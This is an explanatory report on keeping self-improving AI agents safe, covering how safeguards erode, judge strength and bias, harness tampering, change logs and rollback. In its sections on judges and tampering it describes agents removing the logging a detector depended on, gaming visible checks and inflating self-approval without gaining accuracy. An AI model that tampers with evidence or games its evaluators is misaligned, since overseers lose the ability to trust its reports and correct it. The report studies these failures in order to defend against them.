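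The results for 120 tasks are less certain, because the researchers drew those batches from a smaller pool and some tasks appeared more than once. Counting each task only once would have reversed 4 of the 10 deletions that the gate accepted. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

### The effect of changing the model

Testing directly for harm on a large set of tasks can protect the only safeguard against a danger, but it does not preserve the margin that backup safeguards provide. One AppWorld gate ran each new combination of safeguards twice on 60 trap tasks and rejected any deletion that caused new harm. None of its six loops ended unprotected, but five finished with a margin of only 1. When So and colleagues used a version of OpsSim in which each danger had exactly one safeguard, the same gate kept every safeguard.

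The lost margin mattered when the researchers reused the harness with another model, as an operator might do to save money. In one loop, the gate checked every trap task in its batch for new harm but still accepted three deletions, which left only the matching rule. The final harness misused a login in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. The original harness caused no misuse with either model.

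Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner labels. It misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 when it kept only the labels, and in 89 of 200 without them. Two safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another, so a margin measured with DeepSeek is only a rough guide to how safe the harness will be with other models.

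It is uncertain how large the danger is in practice. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, lost margin made little difference as long as the harness was still protected under DeepSeek. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customers' records, even after the researchers had deleted the instruction to do so.

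An improver can also weaken protection without deleting a safeguard. So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times on the AppWorld harness. All three final versions kept the safety rules word for word, but two had rewritten the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, these two versions misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, while the original harness had no misuse in 80. Three GEPA runs with so few incidents are only suggestive, but a reviewer who compared just the safety rules would have found no change.

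The researchers recorded their predictions before each round of experiments. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 behind the main claims held as stated. Most of the other seven were right about the direction but too strong or too weak. Two misses were more serious, because gates that tested for harm were less reliable than expected. In one case, the researchers predicted that a gate would keep all six loops protected, but five lost protection. The predictions about batch size all held, which makes that part of the study more convincing than the overall record suggests.

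### Preserving the margin

So and colleagues tested two ways to preserve overlapping safeguards. The first freezes the safety text so that the improver can't change it. The second tests each proposed version several times, removing a different safeguard each time, and accepts the version only if the agent stays protected in every test. The table shows the results in the version of OpsSim where the safeguards were burdensome. The original harness solved 27% of the tasks in this version.

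| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| Require a significant gain | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Freeze the rule about asking the owner | 0 of 6 | 95% |
| Test with each safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 65% |

Freezing one rule lowered task success by about 5 points. Testing with each safeguard removed lowered it by about 35, because this method kept three safeguards and each used up some of the agent's limited steps. On AppWorld, where the safeguards added almost no overhead, the same method did not measurably lower task success. Its final versions misused logins in 3.7% of runs with Qwen3-30B, compared with 47.9% for the gate that accepted any higher score. It also needed 30 extra runs for each safeguard it removed for testing.

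Freezing safety text takes fewer resources, but developers have to know which text matters. In OpsSim, the researchers already knew that the rule about asking the owner was enough to protect DeepSeek. Freezing also leaves other text open to change. In one AppWorld loop with frozen safety text, the improver added a tip elsewhere in the harness that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". Testing with each safeguard removed checks whether the safeguard is present and whether the others can make up for its absence, but not how it is worded. In all three loops where a language model could rewrite the text freely, this gate allowed the matching rule to become weaker.

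The airline could combine the methods by freezing the code that waits for a customer to type "yes" and testing the prompt line with that code switched off. It would have to repeat those tests if it later moved the agent to a cheaper model, because the new model might not follow the prompt line even though the old one did.

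## Keeping the judge independent of the system it judges

A gate can enforce a constraint only if its judge can detect violations. If the airline's judge can't distinguish wanted cancellations from unwanted ones, every version of the agent will look safe, with or without its safeguards. The judge can fail in this way because it is weak, and an auditor that makes the same mistakes may then miss the problem. It may also fail because the system has changed the judge or the records it reads.

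### Measuring a judge's strength

Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. If 95% of the airline's conversations go well, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, a preprint from the software company Uniphore, instead use verifier strength, the correlation between a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference:

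$$\sigma = \frac{A R - A' R'}{\sqrt{(A+A')(R+R')(A+R')(R+A')}}$$

$A$ and $R$ count the judge's correct approvals and rejections, and $A'$ and $R'$ count its wrong ones. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a judge that always returns the same verdict scores 0.

Wang and Qi measured several judges on a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service. Their reference was a program that mostly checked whether the booking database ended up in the right state. It passed 38 of 80 conversations and failed 42. A model judge wrongly approved 4 of the failures and wrongly rejected 8 of the successes, so its strength was

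$$\frac{30 \times 38 - 4 \times 8}{\sqrt{34 \times 46 \times 38 \times 42}} \approx 0.70$$

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.00. All 4 wrong approvals came from repeated attempts at one task, and the 8 wrong rejections came from two tasks.

Judges of similar strength can also make different mistakes. A program that checked whether the agent took the expected actions scored 0.67. It wrongly approved 21% of the failures, compared with 10% for the model judge, but wrongly rejected fewer successes. Wrong approvals matter more at a gate because they let harmful changes through, so the airline should set a separate limit on them. To show that a judge wrongly approves at most 5% of failures, the airline would need to test it on about 59 different failed tasks, and the judge would have to reject them all.

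There is little direct evidence that a weaker judge will choose worse changes, though it seems obvious. Wang and Qi weakened a judge by randomly flipping more and more of the reference's verdicts. As the judge's strength fell from 1 to 0, the chosen version's pass rate dropped by up to 6.7 points. With only 20 test tasks, this trend could be due to chance, and the same experiment on a simulated shop showed no trend. The candidates were too similar for a bad choice to make much difference.

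### A judge that kept returning the same score

Wang and Qi also found a judge at their own company that had stopped measuring part of what it was supposed to. Before the company's platform retrains a model on past conversations, a model judge scores the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1. The score should fall if one kind of task supplies most of the examples.

The judge was given training sets with three kinds of task, and the share of the most common kind was raised from 33% to 83%. The judge returned 0.25 in all 40 runs. It reported no error, so anyone watching would have seen an apparently normal score.

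The same thing happened in 9 of the 37 configurations tested. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but that model was used in 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that the model was the cause. A comparison on identical inputs suggests it was, because the two larger models changed their scores as the imbalance grew. The smallest model did work in some cases, such as with six kinds of task, where its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37.

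Wang and Qi propose a cheap test for this failure, which they call deleting the signal.

1. Copy a real input and remove all information about the property that the judge should measure.
2. Run the judge the same number of times on both versions.
3. If the scores are the same, the judge is ignoring the property.

The airline could take conversations in which the customer agreed to a cancellation and delete the agreement from the transcript. A judge that checks for wrong cancellations should then give a worse score. A different score shows that the judge uses this information, but not how well, so the airline would still have to measure the judge's strength. It would also have to repeat the test after any change to the judge's model, prompt or request format.

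A more explicit instruction fixed the company's judge. When the prompt capped the score at 0.10 for any training set in which one task supplied more than half the examples, the judge stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it had never scored the same sets that low.

### Errors that the auditor shares

A judge can agree with the reference most of the time and still have a bias that the improvement loop exploits. Suppose the airline's judge gives higher scores to replies that sound confident. The improver's accepted changes gradually make the agent sound more confident, and its score rises whether or not customers get better help. An auditor who uses another model to grade new conversations may see the same false improvement.

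Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe this with a simple model. For a version $c$ of the system, let $u(c)$ be its true quality and $b(c)$ the amount by which the judge's bias raises its score. The judge's score and the auditor's score are

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \text{noise}, \qquad a(c) = u(c) + \lambda\, b(c) + \text{noise}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much of the judge's bias the auditor shares. It is 1 if the auditor uses the same judge in the same way, and 0 if the auditor's errors have nothing to do with that bias. If the auditor's noise averages to zero, then on average

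$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\big[b(\text{final}) - b(\text{start})\big]$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and each accepted change raises the bias by 0.02. After ten changes the bias has risen by 0.20, so the audit overstates the gain by 0.10. If the agent hasn't improved at all, the judge's score still rises by 0.20, and the audit appears to confirm half of that gain.

An audit needs both tasks that the loop hasn't used and a grader that doesn't share the judge's errors. New tasks correct for the lucky results that accumulate when a gate reuses its tests, but a biased grader is still biased on new tasks, and adding more of them makes its result more precise without correcting the bias.

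Measuring the bias shared by the judge and the audit requires a third evaluator whose errors are unrelated to theirs, such as a panel of people or a program that checks the booking database. In the example, this evaluator would measure no gain, which would show that the judge's score was off by 0.20 and the audit's by 0.10.

### Approval without correct answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgments. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the answers the model had accepted more likely than those it had rejected, and the process ran a second time. A separate program compared the final answers with the key but played no part in the training.

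On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the model approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, approval barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflated approval came from the judge, not the training method.

Judges that had no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers. The table gives results from one of three runs. The last column is each judge's increase divided by the trained model's increase, a rough estimate of $\lambda$ for wrong answers.

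| Judge | Wrong answers approved before | After | Rough $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original model | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |

A judge from another developer therefore shared less of the bias, but still much of it. Requiring Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama to agree didn't solve the problem either, because they unanimously approved 55% of the wrong answers in this run and about 65% on average across the three runs.

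The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong, because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept that share high by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, approval rose without a rise in accuracy in three of five runs. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that a system mostly fails, which are also the tasks where its developers most want improvement.

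Changing how the judge worked helped much more than adding judges. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer, it still approved 71.9% of the wrong ones, but it approved only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. A judge that answers independently approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of wrong approvals can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

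Committing to an answer first works only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, it made the smallest judge worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. The airline's judge could list the booking changes a customer's request calls for before it sees what the agent did, but an apology would be harder to check this way because it can be worded in many acceptable ways.

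### Robots that passed their tests

A judge that isn't a language model can also approve the wrong thing. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, gives a fuller account of the robot that in 123 rounds never managed to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. The judge used a spherical boundary to decide what the robot's arm could reach, and the robot learned to stop on that boundary. The judge's rule was wrong, so the grasps that followed failed.

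Checking only the final outcome could also mislead. In a simpler task, the robot had to put an object in a sink. Most of its few successes were accidents in which the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell in anyway.

Only people could edit this judge, so the agents had not tampered with it. The loop selected changes that passed the tests, and some of the tests were wrong. Wang argues that a more capable improver would find such errors faster. This was one long experiment without controls, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives a general reason to expect the problem. An automatic check can miss a fault that its sensors don't detect, and a robot may then learn the faulty action.

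*ReSkill* (2026) describes a more successful robotics system that tests each proposed change on the complete task. Average success on ten tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%, although the evaluation used the same fixed layouts that guided the changes. The tests of single steps remained unreliable. In one tool-storage task, 24 of the last 26 failures had passed every single-step test. A loop that relied on those tests would have had little information about what still needed fixing.

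### When the system changes the evidence

A good judge can also reach the wrong verdict if the system being judged controls the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from making up the results of tools they had never run. A detector checked the logs for markers left by real tool use. One agent left the detector's code unchanged but removed the logging it relied on, despite instructions not to, and so received a good score without solving the problem.

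Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the checks more often when the checks weren't hidden. Hiding a check may therefore help, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence.

Wang, Zhang and Shao call a wider class of such changes harness tampering. It covers edits that raise a measured result without improving ability, and edits that break a condition the harness should meet, such as keeping complete records. Tampering can occur in the parts of the harness that run, evaluate or select a version, record its result, or pass information to later versions. The definition depends on what an edit does, so a finding of tampering doesn't imply that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

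A model, GPT-5.6 Luna, examined published runs of five systems. The table shows how many iterations it flagged and the average number of flagged edits the best final agents had inherited.

| System | What it changes | Iterations flagged | Flagged edits in the best final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | Agents and their improver | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 3.5 |
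| ScientistOne | Research files and settings | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In runs of Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine lasting 80 to 100 iterations, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present at the end. Reviewers who looked only at recent changes would have missed them.

The percentages are probably unreliable as measures of how common tampering is. In tests with known answers, Luna flagged 74.9% of the harmful edits and 6.3% of the harmless ones. If each harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Systems that make larger changes would then look worse even if they tampered no more often than others. Inherited counts may also include false alarms.

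A flagged edit also doesn't prove that the published scores were wrong. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, even though the main experiments kept the official evaluation fixed. Many of these edits probably affected only the tests the agents ran for themselves. Those tests still matter because their results can guide later changes.

### Keeping the judge out of reach

The airline can prevent much of this by storing the judge, its tests, the scores and the logs where neither the agent nor the improver can change them. The booking system should record each cancellation itself, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's log. The improver can work from copies of the development logs.

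The judge should also avoid relying on the agent's summary of a conversation. If the agent writes "customer agreed to cancel", the judge can check the customer's messages and the booking database, so an agent that has learned to write reassuring summaries gains nothing from them.

The component that proposes a change should have no part in judging it. Otherwise its mistakes affect both the proposal and the judgment, as they did in Zhou's experiment, where one model wrote the answers and approved them. Using a different model as the judge only partly solves this, as the judges from other developers showed. The airline should still measure the judge's strength and have it work out the right booking changes before it sees the agent's.

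Tests may be flawed even if nobody can alter them. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of the test tasks given to Hyperagents encouraged agents to skip a standard security check. The improver added a lasting instruction to skip it. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after the system had continued to evolve on clean tests. The improver could not alter the judge, but the tasks rewarded the wrong behavior.

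### When a fixed judge is outgrown

There are serious objections to keeping a judge fixed. If an agent reaches the top score, the judge can't distinguish a better version from an equal one. The agent may also gain abilities that the tests don't cover, as the airline's agent did when it built its rebooking tool. And for some work, such as writing scientific papers, there may be no automatic test to keep fixed.

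The robotics study strengthens the objection. People made 113 repairs to the judge and the rest of the testing harness, about twice the number of skill changes the loop accepted. When the agent declined to change a skill and explained why, it often identified a real fault in the harness. A rule that stopped the system from even suggesting changes to its judge would lose this information.

But changing the judge can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose January's agent handles 90% of conversations correctly under the original scoring rule. In June the airline stops counting a cancelled and reinstated booking as an error, which would raise the same agent's score to 94%. If December's agent also scores 94%, a chart of the monthly scores shows a 4-point gain although the agent hasn't improved. The airline can avoid the mistake by scoring both agents under both rules.

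*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its judges while limiting this danger. The system divides a run into periods called epochs.

1. One judge grades all the agents that need a judge during an epoch, and it stays frozen until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops new judges and tests them on a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as human grades for mathematical proofs.
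3. At the end of the epoch, a new judge replaces the old one only if it has a higher score on those examples. The score is a cautious estimate that allows for limited testing.
4. The system discards all scores that depended on the old judge and grades earlier agents again when it needs them.

The fixed examples stop the system from choosing a judge merely because it is generous to the current agents. If the measured score of each judge is within $\eta$ of its true score on the examples, picking the highest measured score gives

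$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

where $Q$ is the true score. With errors of up to 2 points, a replacement could therefore be as much as 4 points worse. Scoring every judge on the whole set removes this source of error, but the set may still fail to represent future work.

In this system, the same program edits both agents and judges. In a run on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both used, which could give an agent and its next judge the same faults. The frozen judge, the fixed examples and the scoring code keep the two separate, because the program cannot edit any of them during an epoch.

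On DeepSWE, the system's best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system whose evaluation never changed. The agent still had to pass ordinary software tests, and the evolving judge's code reviews provided an additional signal. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, 71.7% to 69.9%. These results support the claim that a changing judge can help when independent tests remain in place.

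The evidence from scientific writing is weaker. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the evolved writers and 21.8% of those from the comparison system, but the panel may share some of the judges' errors. The fixed examples tested how well the judges agreed with human decisions on existing papers. They didn't test the new papers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng likewise note that a fixed reference can be used to compare successive judges, but not the work they grade.

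Iacob and colleagues found one such error in reviewers, which were too lenient toward papers written by AI. They added to the selection test papers that the previous judge had accepted, and rewarded new judges for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI work. This is a useful correction for a known bias, but it could also teach a judge to reject good papers, since some of the earlier acceptances may have been right.

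Eventually, the trusted examples may need to change too. The airline's original set would contain no conversations about the rebooking tool, so a judge could score perfectly on that set and still miss the lost fares. Staff would have to label new rebooking conversations, keep them hidden from the improver, and score both the old and the new judge on the original and extended sets. If the new judge did better only on rebooking and worse on ordinary cancellations, the airline could use it for rebooking and keep the old judge for everything else.

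## Recording changes and rolling them back

Even an independent judge will approve some bad changes, and the airline then has to find and undo them. Suppose its staff learn that customers have been losing fares for six weeks. They need to know what changed six weeks ago, why it passed the gate, what the agent has changed since, and which earlier version they can return to. They can find this out only if the system recorded the information at the time.

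### What a change record needs

A usable record lets someone who had no part in a change understand the decision and reverse it.

| Entry | What the airline would store for the rebooking tool |
|---|---|
| Change | The tool's code and the edit that made it available to the agent |
| Author | The version of the improver, the model it used and the logs it had read |
| Evidence | The test conversations, both versions' results and the version of the judge |
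| Approval | The acceptance rule, its decision and the name of anyone who signed off |
| Version running | An identifier covering the prompt, memory, tools, code and weights in use |
| Version to restore | A complete copy of the agent from just before the change |

If staff later find a fault in the judge, they can use the evidence entries to list every change it approved. The record should also include rejected proposals, because a success on the ninety-ninth attempt is weaker evidence than a success on the first.

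The identifier can be a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. Staff can compare checksums to check that the running agent is the approved one, without reading the files of either version. But if the agent writes to its memory in every conversation, its checksum will no longer match after the first conversation. The airline would have to log each memory entry as a separate change, or let new memories take effect only at scheduled releases.

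*RegenHarness*, a preprint by Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), describes a similar record for robots. The design lets a system revise the rules and templates in a robot's harness, but not the checks that decide whether a task is complete. Every proposed revision comes with a change manifest, which names the affected component, the execution records that prompted the revision, the intended effect and the version to roll back to. The system releases the revision only if it passes a fixed set of tests, improves a measure chosen in advance and is authorised.

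A robot keeps the same version throughout a mission, so each mission's log covers a single version. The airline could likewise let each conversation finish with the version that began it. Otherwise, staff might blame the new version for a promise the old one made earlier in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate the harness with robot missions, so the manifest is better seen as a sensible design than as a tested method of controlling self-improvement. Still, one mission shows why a record needs to include history as well as the current state. A four-legged robot had to walk a circuit and return to its starting point. It began 0.23 m from its goal, already within the 0.40 m that counted as arrival, so a check of its position alone would have reported success before it moved. The log recorded that it went as far as 6.20 m away and came back. Similarly, the airline agent's prompt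 today could be identical to January's even if it contained a harmful line throughout June.

### Event logs, replay and branches

The airline could go further and record everything the agent does. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software for running agents that uses the log as the primary record. The software only adds events to the log, and it calculates the agent's current state, including its rules, from those events. Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, a time, the person or component responsible, and a pointer to the event that caused it, if there is one. An auditor could follow these pointers back from a lost fare to the tool call, and from there to the change that introduced the tool.

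Rerunning an agent doesn't reliably reproduce its history, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. ActiveGraph therefore stores every model response and tool result along with a code computed from the exact request. When the same request comes up in a replay, the software uses the stored response instead of making a new call.

Replay has two modes. A permissive replay makes a fresh call if a request has changed, for instance because someone edited the prompt. A strict replay compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. A strict replay that runs to the end shows that the log contains enough information to reproduce the run, but not that the agent's decisions were good or that the recorded tool results were true.

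An auditor can also use the log to test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The auditor copies the log up to a chosen event, changes something, and lets the agent continue from there. In a 200-step run with a change at step 150, only the steps from 150 onwards need new model calls. A program then lists the differences between the original run and the new one. The airline could take the log of a simulated conversation in which a customer lost a fare, copy it up to just before the agent used the rebooking tool, and rerun the rest without the tool.

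One branch with the tool and one without it would be weak evidence, because the agent and the simulated customer could also behave differently by chance. The airline should run several of each.

Nakajima demonstrated ActiveGraph on investment research into three invented companies. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a reader could trace every claim in the final reports to the call that produced it. The demonstration used prerecorded responses, and Nakajima did not build or measure a self-improving agent. Nakajima suggests that the log would make self-modifications easier to audit and reverse, which seems plausible but is untested.

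Replays take longer as the log grows, because the software can't yet start from a saved midpoint. A complete log of customer conversations also contains private information, so Pu and colleagues recommend including access to audit logs in any privacy assessment.

### Deciding when to roll back

Some problems justify an immediate rollback. If a new version reveals a booking to a stranger, the airline should restore the previous version before investigating. It should also reconsider any change whose supporting evidence turns out to be unreliable, such as one approved by a judge that was later found to give every version the same score. A change that was harmless at first may cause problems later, as may have happened when approved rules accumulated in the AppWorld experiment.

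Often, though, the only warning is that an expected gain has shrunk. Suppose a new version raised the share of successful conversations from 57% to 62% on the gate's tests. A month later, the airline runs the old and new versions on 400 fresh tasks, and their results differ on 68 (17%). Only the new version succeeds on 36 of those, and only the old version on the other 32. The measured gain is therefore 4 tasks in 400, or 1 point, down from 5.

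If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, $\Delta$ is the measured gain and $n$ is the number of tasks, a 95% interval for the true gain is approximately

$$\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} = 0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17-0.0001}{400}} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.04$$

The true gain could therefore be anywhere from −3 to +5 points, a range that includes the original gain, no gain and a moderate loss. Whether the airline keeps the change depends on which rule it uses. The table gives each rule's decision in this case and the chance that the rule would restore the old version for three possible true effects.

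| Rule | Decision here | True effect −3 | True effect 0 | True effect +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore only if the whole interval is below zero | Keep | 31% | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
| Restore if the new version scored lower | Keep | 93% | about 50% | 1% |
| Restore unless the whole interval is above zero | Restore | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 32% |

The first rule has a more than two-thirds chance of keeping a version that is 3 points worse, and the last has about a one-third chance of discarding a real 5-point gain. Neither rule suits every change, because the relative harm of these mistakes varies. The airline might keep a new greeting unless it clearly did harm, but restore the old cancellation procedure unless the new one clearly helped. It should choose the rule before seeing the result, because afterwards it could easily pick whichever rule gave the answer it preferred. A larger test would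 also help, although narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 1,600 tasks.

The airline also has to retest the old version, because the fresh tasks may be harder than the original ones. Suppose the old version scored 57% on the original tasks but scores only 55% on the fresh ones. A new version that scores 56% on the fresh tasks is then an improvement, although it would look worse if compared with the stored score of 57%.

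Differences of this kind can be large. In an experiment by Wang and Qi, the version that a loop selected scored 20 points higher on the tasks used to select it than on held-out tasks, even though the judge made no errors. They attribute about 9 points to differences between the two sets of tasks, which affected every version, and about 11 to selecting a version that had scored well by luck. The experiment used so few tasks that none of these figures was clearly above zero, and the same experiment in a simulated shop found no such gap. Accepting a change only if the lower end of its interval is good enough should reduce the part due to luck, though Wang and Qi haven't tested this.

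### Finding a version that still works

Retesting also shows whether the old version is still fit to use. It may have passed every test when the airline last used it but be unsafe under current conditions.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), studies this problem with small programs that decide whether an action is authorised. The original programs checked a user's permission before every action. Language models then edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. Some edited versions saved the result of the permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. These versions passed all the tests.

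The researchers then changed the environment so that permission also depended on an approval elsewhere, which someone could withdraw without changing the token. The programs with saved results kept acting after the approval was withdrawn, while the original programs still worked correctly because they checked permission every time.

In one experiment, the improvement loop kept an archive of programs and chose among them by score. Of 48 runs, 22 kept selecting an unsafe program because the archive still held its old, high score. All 22 of those archives also contained a correct program. When the researchers recalculated the scores under the new conditions, none of the 48 runs ended with a program that failed the updated tests. Separately composed tests caught faults that the updated tests missed, and on these, 3 runs still ended with an unsafe program, compared with 25 when the loop used the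 old scores.

The loop also has to recheck the program that is running. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues retested the programs used as starting points for new edits but let the loop choose which program to run based on old scores. This left 22 of 72 runs unsafe, the same number as with no retesting. When they retested the programs chosen to run, no run was unsafe on the updated tests.

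Gates often have a related gap. If every proposed change fails, the gate keeps the existing program, even if that has failed too. The researchers gave two language models 42 unsafe programs each to repair. In 14 cases across the two models, the existing program and both proposed repairs failed. In all 14, keeping the existing program left unsafe code running, while restoring the original was safe. The researchers knew that the originals were correct, so this was expected, but it shows that a gate needs an instruction for when nothing passes.

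Zhang and colleagues recommend restoring an earlier version that passes the current tests, and pausing the system if none does. In their main study, loops that followed this rule always ended with fully correct programs, which cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the saving if a program runs only a few times. The airline could apply the same rule by sending customers to human staff whenever no version passes. But choosing a fallback would be harder for the airline, because its original agent also made mistakes and the airline has no complete definition of correct service.

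### How well an undo restores behavior

Wang and Qi propose three measures of how easily a change can be reversed. Re-approval, written $g$, is 0 if the operator can restore a stored copy, and 1 if the system must create an undo that needs its own approval. Restoration fidelity is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change. Blast radius is the share of tasks whose outcome changed while the new version was in use.

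They measured these with prompt edits to an agent in a simulated airline. Outcomes vary by chance, so they first ran the unchanged agent twice and counted how many tasks came out the same. A change has a measurable effect only if outcomes differ more than they did between those two runs.

| Measure | Agent with no change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcomes after restoring a stored copy | 95% | 95% |
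| Same outcomes after a newly written undo | 98% | 75%, 83% and 90% |
| Outcomes altered while a change was in use | 8% | 24%, 28% and 24% |

Restoring the stored prompt brought back the old behavior, to within ordinary variation. This is expected because the restored prompt was identical to the original.

To simulate a system that had lost its old version, Wang and Qi hid the original prompt and asked a model to undo the change. On average, its three attempts fell 16 points short of ordinary variation. The gate rejected all three, so a real system would have been stuck with the change. The attempts were similar to one another, and the researchers tested them on different tasks from those used for the stored copy, so the exact shortfall may not apply elsewhere.

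The blast radius is the more worrying result. Beyond ordinary variation, the three changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks. Across the three tests of 50 tasks, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so an operator who watched only the overall success rate would have seen almost no effect, even though a different group of customers was now getting poor service. Restoring the old prompt wouldn't help the customers who had already been served poorly.

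A prompt is easy to copy and restore, but a change is harder to reverse if it affects several parts of a harness or if staff want to keep later changes. The preprint *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested undo instructions that a language model wrote along with each change.

Undoing a change often requires information from before it was made. If the change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the new settings contain only the 60, so the system must have saved the 30. If there was no limit before, the undo must delete the setting. When a change has several steps, the system must undo the last step first and work backward, because later steps may rely on earlier ones.

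The model wrote changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of them improved the harness. Of those 478, 197 (41%) had undo instructions that failed when the researchers tried them from a range of starting conditions. All 197 involved more than simple settings, and the model failed to repair any of them using the original set of undo commands.

In most cases those commands couldn't have worked, because they didn't cover things like files and network connections. Sah and colleagues added commands for these, and the model then wrote working undo instructions for 142 of the 143 changes that needed the new commands. The original commands were sufficient for another 48 changes, and the model fixed its undo instructions for 38 of these once it received details of what they had failed to restore.

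These tests used simulated harnesses and kept the changes fixed, but they suggest that a gate should apply and reverse each change in a test environment before accepting it. The airline would then discover a missing undo command before it needed to reverse a change.

### Which changes can go live without a person

Wang and Qi turn re-approval into a rule for unattended changes. A change may go live without human sign-off only if

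$$g = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma \ge \sigma_{\min}$$

where $\sigma$ is verifier strength, the judge's measured agreement with a trusted reference, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is a minimum set by the operator. If nobody has measured one of these quantities, a person has to decide.

A strong judge and a stored copy can't substitute for each other. Even a strong judge makes occasional mistakes, which could be permanent without a stored copy. A stored copy makes mistakes reversible, but if the judge is weak, the system could keep installing and removing bad changes.

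On their company's platform, the rule allows prompt, tool and skill edits to go live automatically. Updates to a model's weights need human approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the judge for those updates might fail without warning. Retraining that overwrites the only copy of a model needs human approval however good the judge is.

The platform records refusals separately from rejections. A rejected change did worse in testing, while a refused change lacks a stored copy or a judge of known strength. Staff can therefore see which changes are waiting and what each one lacks. If the platform counted both as rejections, a useful change could wait indefinitely because nobody had measured the judge.

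The rule is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Wang and Qi derived it from one platform, and prompt edits were the only changes they tested end to end. They also couldn't determine a general value for $\sigma_{\min}$, because the point at which a weak judge began choosing worse changes depended on how many test runs the gate averaged.

More seriously, neither condition limits the harm a change can do before someone reverses it. The airline's rebooking tool could satisfy the rule, since its code is easy to remove and the judge might be accurate on ordinary conversations, but it would still cancel real tickets. The airline should also require a person to approve any change that gives the agent a new way to take actions it can't undo, and should try such changes on a small share of customers first.

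### What rollback leaves behind

Removing the rebooking tool doesn't return the lost fares. Replaying a log can recreate the agent's earlier state, but as Nakajima points out, any tool that affects the outside world already did so when it first ran. Similarly, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged.

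Pu and colleagues recommend recording the restored state of the system separately from the effects that remain outside it. For the airline, this would mean listing every ticket the tool cancelled and what the airline has done for each customer. Staff would also have to look for actions that the bad version had scheduled but not yet carried out, since these could go ahead after the rollback.

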